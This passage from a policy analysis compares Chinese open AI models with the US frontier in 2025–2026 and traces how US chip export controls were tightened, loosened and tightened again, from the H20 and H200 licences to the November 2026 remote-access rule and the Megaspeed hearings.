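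In the summer of 2026 other Chinese companies overtook DeepSeek and came closer to the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June model, GLM-5.2, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Part of the improvement since V4 may come from a change in the tests, because CAISI no longer used ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark on which V4-Pro did poorly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4-Pro.

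Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web pages and other visible parts of software, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

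Government testers at CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much larger gap in hacking, according to their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On another benchmark, the testers asked the models to take control of a program through each of 41 flaws. The best American models succeeded with 20 on average and K3 with none.

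By the autumn Moonshot had closed some of this gap too. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's October model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new tests. The institute concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July.

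The most recent estimates of the lag in general ability are lower. Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time and counted the days since a closed model first reached the same score. When each model became available to download, the lag was 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro had gone on sale 12 days earlier, so its lag was 52 days counting from that launch.

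But a model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. By 3 December nobody had released a better open model, and K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after K3. If its next model takes as long, the lag could grow from two months to about five, unless another Chinese company releases a better model first. At launch, K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

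The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. If it doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. Mozilla finds that open models' task length is doubling faster than closed models', every 3.9 months.

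Most measures therefore suggest that the gap narrowed during 2026, even though DeepSeek no longer leads among Chinese developers. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. Forecasts made since the US restricted overseas data centres in November suggest the gap could widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. A Chinese telecoms analyst told Tao that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive.

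### What else affects the lag

To know how much of the lag the export controls caused, one would have to know how long it would have been without them. If V4 would have been seven months behind anyway, the controls account for one month of the eight-month lag CAISI reported, but if it would have been two months behind, they account for six. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it cannot show what the lag was before them.

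Chinese companies would lag even if they could buy any chip, because they have less money. ChinaTalk estimates that Gulf investors have put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, and about $100 million into Zhipu and MiniMax. DeepSeek has also lost core research staff to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, according to the Shanghai news site The Paper, which ChinaTalk quotes. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips probably also delayed V4 by months, and the export controls are only partly to blame.

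Distillation can shorten the lag without any improvement in China's chips, but it is unlikely to be the only reason the lag has shortened. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit the Chinese companies' efficiency.

Amazon can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford, yet its open model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out on 1 December 2026, by Raschka's count. That is nearly three times the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at release. Access to chips is therefore not enough to keep a company at the frontier. But researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in Moonshot's recent models, so Moonshot's short lag doesn't show that China can do without American chips.

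### How the early predictions turned out

Brundage doubted that DeepSeek could follow OpenAI from o1 to o3 as quickly as it had matched o1, and he was right. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores 146.8. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, seven and a half months after o3's release. The margins of error overlap, so V3.2 may have matched o3, but it took far longer than two months. One of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 145.3 three months after o3's release, so a chip shortage that affected all Chinese companies cannot fully explain DeepSeek's delay.

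Lennart Heim predicted for RAND that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, but that China would remain far behind in total computing power. The first prediction was wrong, since at the end of the year V3.2 was more than seven points behind GPT-5.2 and nine behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The second seems to have been right, judging by what Alibaba's Justin Lin said in January 2026.

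The gap in chips between DeepSeek and the major American companies has probably grown, as Amodei predicted. He guessed that in January 2025 DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as one of those companies. According to the leaked minutes of 2026, it had about a twentieth of the American leaders' computing power. Both figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI's estimates of training compute also suggest a growing gap. It estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about eight times as much compute to train as V3, and GPT-5 about 18 times as much as V3.1, though it labels its figures for the two American models speculative.

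Heim and Sihao Huang expected Chinese developers to fall behind once training took 100,000 chips. The best test so far is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training it took 5 × 10^26 operations, or nearly five months on 100,000 H100s each running at 400 trillion operations per second. Four months after Grok 4's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within 2.4 points of it on Epoch's index, with less than a hundredth of the compute. This counts against the 100,000-chip threshold, although xAI may have used its chips inefficiently and Moonshot may have gained from distillation.

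Amodei's prediction that few companies would be able to build good reasoning models has fared worst. In late 2025 CAISI observed that more Chinese companies were working at their country's frontier, and in 2026 Zhipu and Moonshot overtook DeepSeek. The prediction depends on how expensive reinforcement learning becomes, and the Chinese companies do not publish what they spend on it. It had no deadline, so it could still come true. The warnings from Moonshot and Tencent in November 2026 are the best sign so far that it might.

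## What policymakers concluded and did

American officials had to decide what DeepSeek meant for chip policy long before anyone had measured how far its models lagged. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the government tightened its rules, loosened them and tightened them again. Members of Congress often named DeepSeek when they argued for stricter controls. The officials who wrote the rules usually gave other reasons, so DeepSeek's influence on most of the rules has to be inferred.

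### The first reactions

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek's release should be "a wake-up call for our industries". According to The Hill, he added that it could be "very much a positive development" because American companies might get the same results for less money. House Speaker Mike Johnson attacked China over AI at the same gathering (Axios, *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"*, 2025).

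David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said DeepSeek proved Trump right to have cancelled President Biden's AI safety rules, since China did not burden its companies with such rules. But Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, points out that China had just adopted extensive safety rules of its own.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, was the first senior figure to link DeepSeek to the chip controls. At his Senate confirmation hearing on 29 January, he said DeepSeek had got around the rules to buy Nvidia's chips and that this had to end. As secretary, he later oversaw both the tightening and the loosening of the controls.

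Experts who spoke to Meyer that week expected the controls to stay. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University estimated that the controls had so far cut China's capacity for training models by only 10 to 15%, and thought they would need another year or two to have a serious effect. The AI Diffusion rule was Biden's late attempt to require licenses for chip sales to most of the world. Robert Trager of Oxford University thought Trump would probably like the rule because it gave Washington leverage over countries that wanted bigger quotas, but Trump's officials abandoned it less than four months later.

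### What Congress heard and recommended

House members heard opposing views in spring 2025. Gregory Allen of CSIS and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress asked for faster and better-staffed enforcement. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, made the argument that scarcity breeds efficiency. She told a House science subcommittee that a Cold War over AI benefits nobody, because people "figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better" (NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*).

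The House Select Committee on the CCP supported stricter controls in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), its report of 16 April. The report accuses DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers, copying American models and using chips that the United States restricts. Its summary opens by quoting an unnamed American AI executive, who thought the country's lead was close to three months, not the 18 that some in the industry claimed. The committee took this as a reason to do more, although someone who thinks the controls are futile could have used the same quotation.

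The House Select Committee's report on DeepSeek made two recommendations. The first was to expand the export controls, enforce them better and address the risks of Chinese AI models. This included more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security and rewards for people who report violations, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025). The second was to prepare for "strategic surprise" by having the Commerce Department closely monitor China's most advanced systems. CAISI began publishing evaluations that September that roughly serve this purpose, and the bureau's 2026 budget included at least $10 million for enforcing the rules on who may use advanced AI chips, though neither step is known to have resulted from the report.

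The House Select Committee on China overstated some of its case. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), lists "illicit chip procurement" as a finding and mentions over 60,000 Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate is about 60,000 with A100s included, but five-sixths of those were types that Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time. DeepSeek is therefore a better argument for changing the rules than for catching smugglers. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, drew roughly that conclusion, saying that export controls matter but that China gains ground every day the United States fails to close loopholes (South Asian Herald).

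The committee also opened an investigation into Nvidia's sales across Asia (FDD, *Probing DeepSeek's Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia*, 2025). It asked Nvidia for its customer lists and its correspondence with DeepSeek.

Other members of Congress wanted to go much further. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would have banned exports of AI technology to China and imports of it from China, presumably including DeepSeek's models. Mintz counted three such bills in April 2025, all in committee.

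### The H20 and the Diffusion rule in spring 2025

The government imposed its first new restriction before the committee's report came out. On 9 April, the government told Nvidia that exporting H20 chips to China now required a licence. According to Nvidia, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

The link to DeepSeek is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one. In late January the Select Committee's two leaders had cited DeepSeek when they asked the White House to consider restricting the H20. That April, the Institute for Progress also connected DeepSeek's cluster with the supercomputer rule. In its press release, the committee credited the administration with working to close the loophole that had allowed H20 exports.

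A month later, on 13 May, the bureau moved to loosen export controls, announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule and would replace it. Officials said that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-class status. Neither reason concerned DeepSeek. The bureau had no replacement ready, so Chinese companies could keep using data centres abroad.

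### The case for selling

In July 2025 Nvidia said that the government had promised to license the H20 after all. The following month Trump agreed to the licenses in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, and the bureau made this a rule in January 2026.

The officials behind these decisions made much the same argument as Jensen Huang, that sales would keep Chinese engineers on American hardware and deny Huawei a protected home market. Lutnick said in July that the aim was to sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology while holding back the best chips. Sacks said it made no sense to hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for it with an outdated product. The H20 was also useful in trade talks, because Washington wanted China to resume exports of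 rare-earth magnets.

DeepSeek fits this argument in two ways, although officials did not base their decisions on its example. V3 suggested that withholding the best chips would not stop a capable Chinese company, which makes a ban less useful. DeepSeek's engineers had also written V3's fastest code only for Nvidia's chips, the kind of dependence Lutnick wanted to preserve.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, used the same reasoning for the H200. He said that selling it under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

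### How the January 2026 rule works

The bureau did not mention DeepSeek when it explained the rule in the Federal Register (2026). It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for chips like the H200, and it now judges each application separately. Besides having the chips tested in an American laboratory, a seller must show that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders
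- total shipments of the chip to China stay at or below half of those to American users
- the buyer will keep the military and other banned users from renting the chips remotely

The cap on shipments is meant to preserve the American lead. For example, Nvidia could send China 600,000 H200s only after shipping 1.2 million to American users, who can also buy as many Blackwell chips as they can afford. The condition about waiting times addresses Allen's complaint that sales to China left American customers short of chips.

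The testing requirement also helps the government collect money. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them into the United States for testing before sending them to China. The day after the bureau released the rule, Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips for foreign customers. Mayer Brown notes that the tariff gave the government the 25% share of H200 sales that Trump had announced in December.

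The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy fails by its own standard. It says that H200s help Chinese companies train better models in the short term, while in the long term China is still replacing American chips with its own. Events in the first months supported the second point. Chinese customs stopped clearing H200s, and officials reportedly told companies to buy them only if necessary. This also gives some support to the argument for selling, because Beijing would have little reason to keep Nvidia out unless it also thought Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei. But the policy can't make China dependent on American chips if China refuses to buy them.

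### DeepSeek as an argument against the H200 sales

Most members of Congress who spoke at a House hearing on 14 January 2026 were sceptical of the new rule. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked Congress to reverse it. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, compared advanced chips to missiles and wanted Congress to review each licence before the government granted it.

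Two weeks later John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, centred a letter to Lutnick on DeepSeek, using correspondence the committee had obtained from Nvidia. When Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek to train more efficiently, he wrote, DeepSeek looked like a civilian laboratory and was on no American blacklist. Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation planners later began using its models. If Nvidia could not foresee that, he argued, no seller can honestly certify that its chips will not serve the military. He wanted strict enforcement "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports".

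Moolenaar identified a real weakness in the rule, but stricter certification would not fix it. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, so the Chinese military can get them without DeepSeek's help. The rule covers the chips and remote access to them, but not what happens to a model after a company has trained it on those chips. The United States would have to stop Chinese companies from training good models at all to keep those models from the Chinese military, which is a much larger aim than keeping chips out of military hands.

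Congress also tried to close gaps in the rules. On 12 January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export controls to cloud services. The House Select Committee on China later investigated how China gets its AI technology. Its *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* listed lawful purchases alongside smuggling and distillation, and recommended the MATCH Act, which aims to get allied countries to adopt the same restrictions as the United States.

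### Closing the gaps abroad in 2026

Chinese companies can get advanced chips abroad by buying them through a foreign subsidiary or by renting them from someone else's data centre. The government acted on subsidiaries first. Under guidance the bureau published on 31 May 2026, a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever its offices are.

Officials and critics disagreed about whether the requirement was new. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) says a spokesperson told reporters that the requirement had existed since 2023 and that the bureau was only clarifying it. The Reuters report in The Standard says the government created the loophole itself when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule a year earlier. The January rule partly supports the bureau, because it set out a policy of refusing licences for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But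 such a policy has no effect on sellers who believe they don't need a licence. A chip industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips were sold this way. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because it had already received a letter about the requirement.

The guidance let data centres keep the chips they already had. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, complained that it also left another gap open, because manufacturers such as TSMC no longer had to check as carefully whether a customer was a front for a Chinese company. Huawei had obtained its dies through such a front.

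The rule on renting followed on 16 November. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement does not mention DeepSeek. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Will DePue published his evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips for V4 only four days before the rule, probably too late to have influenced it.

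The rule works through the hardware. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, on the same scale that the 2023 rule uses for single chips. An H100 or H800 scores about 15,800:

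12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would have scored about 32 million, so the rule would have covered a foreign data centre that rented them to DeepSeek. The 512 H800s it used for R1 score only about 8 million, so DeepSeek could have rented those without triggering the rule if the data centre had no other large Chinese customers. It could also have trained V3 on 750 rented H800s in a little over five months, instead of less than two, if they had worked as efficiently as the larger cluster. The threshold would therefore have slowed DeepSeek in 2024 without stopping it. It is a tighter limit for companies that want to train much larger models, because data centres that share work over a network count as one.

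Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Manufacturers will find it harder to accept orders from chip designers that the US government has not approved, which partly answers McGuire. The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion rule, which officials stopped enforcing 18 months earlier, but revives part of its purpose.

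### What the Megaspeed hearings said about enforcement

Jensen Huang testified in December 2026 about Megaspeed rather than DeepSeek, but his testimony bears on whether the government can enforce any of its chip export controls. US officials suspect that a former Megaspeed executive was spying for China.

The two parties described Huang's closed interview of 1 December differently. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the Republican account, says that Huang had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but would not say whether he stood by his earlier denials. His admission to the Senate Banking Committee two days later settled the matter, though he did not accept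 that Megaspeed was responsible. His prepared statement for the House says that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed diverted nothing.

The government's own conduct may matter more. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Nvidia says it did so voluntarily. The government had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for sales to it. Such a letter can take effect immediately, as did the 2022 letter that stopped A100 sales to China.

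If Nvidia's account is right, officials suspected a buyer and had a quick way to stop its purchases, but did not use it. This fits Allen's complaint about weak enforcement. Both parties now want to know why officials did not act. Meeks asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns, and Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, ordered Lutnick to preserve the department's records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. That may be why the bureau said, when it announced the November rule, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

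Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that the government would tighten the controls if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China.

### Bans on DeepSeek in government

Many governments also banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. Texas did so for state employees on 31 January 2025, and Australia for its federal government on 4 February. Members of both parties in the US House proposed a similar ban for federal agencies that month. Supporters of these bans worried that the app stores conversations and other personal data in China, where the authorities can demand them, a concern unrelated to which chips DeepSeek used.

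Banning the app does not address risks in the model itself, which anyone can run on their own computers without sending data to China. Moolenaar's letter cites tests that the security company CrowdStrike ran on a downloaded copy of R1. R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as the Uyghurs. CrowdStrike could not determine why. Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to propose rules for the use of Chinese models in the United States.

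### How China used the case

Chinese officials treated DeepSeek as proof that the controls had backfired. In March 2025 Foreign Minister Wang Yi listed it among China's technological achievements and said that blockades lead to breakthroughs. State media were still making the argument in November 2026. That month, Tao reported in the Global Times that developers could run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend chips, and quoted an analyst who expected a long halt in Nvidia's shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips.

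China's Commerce Ministry nevertheless protested the November rule, saying it interfered with normal trade and disrupted global supply chains. A government that thought the controls were helping its industry would have less reason to object to them. Tao concedes in the article that tighter rules could limit China's access to advanced computing power.

### Which reading each measure rests on

People who think the controls work with a delay mostly want the government to keep them and wait, so their influence is easiest to see in the rules that did not change. Officials loosened the controls twice but never allowed Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China. The January 2026 rule combines two views, allowing sales to compete with Huawei but limiting them because total computing power matters.

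| Measure | Did officials cite DeepSeek? | Reading it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | No; they cited supercomputers | The rules were badly drawn |
| End of the Diffusion rule, May 2025 | No; they cited companies and allies | None of the three |
| Return of H20 sales, summer 2025 | Not as a main reason | The controls are self-defeating |
| H200 sales, December 2025 and January 2026 | Not in the rule; opponents did | Self-defeating for the sales, working with a delay for the cap |
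| Guidance on foreign subsidiaries, May 2026 | No | The rules were badly enforced |
| Rule on remote access, November 2026 | Not in the announcement | The rules were badly drawn |
| Bans on government devices, from January 2025 | Yes | None; they concern data security |
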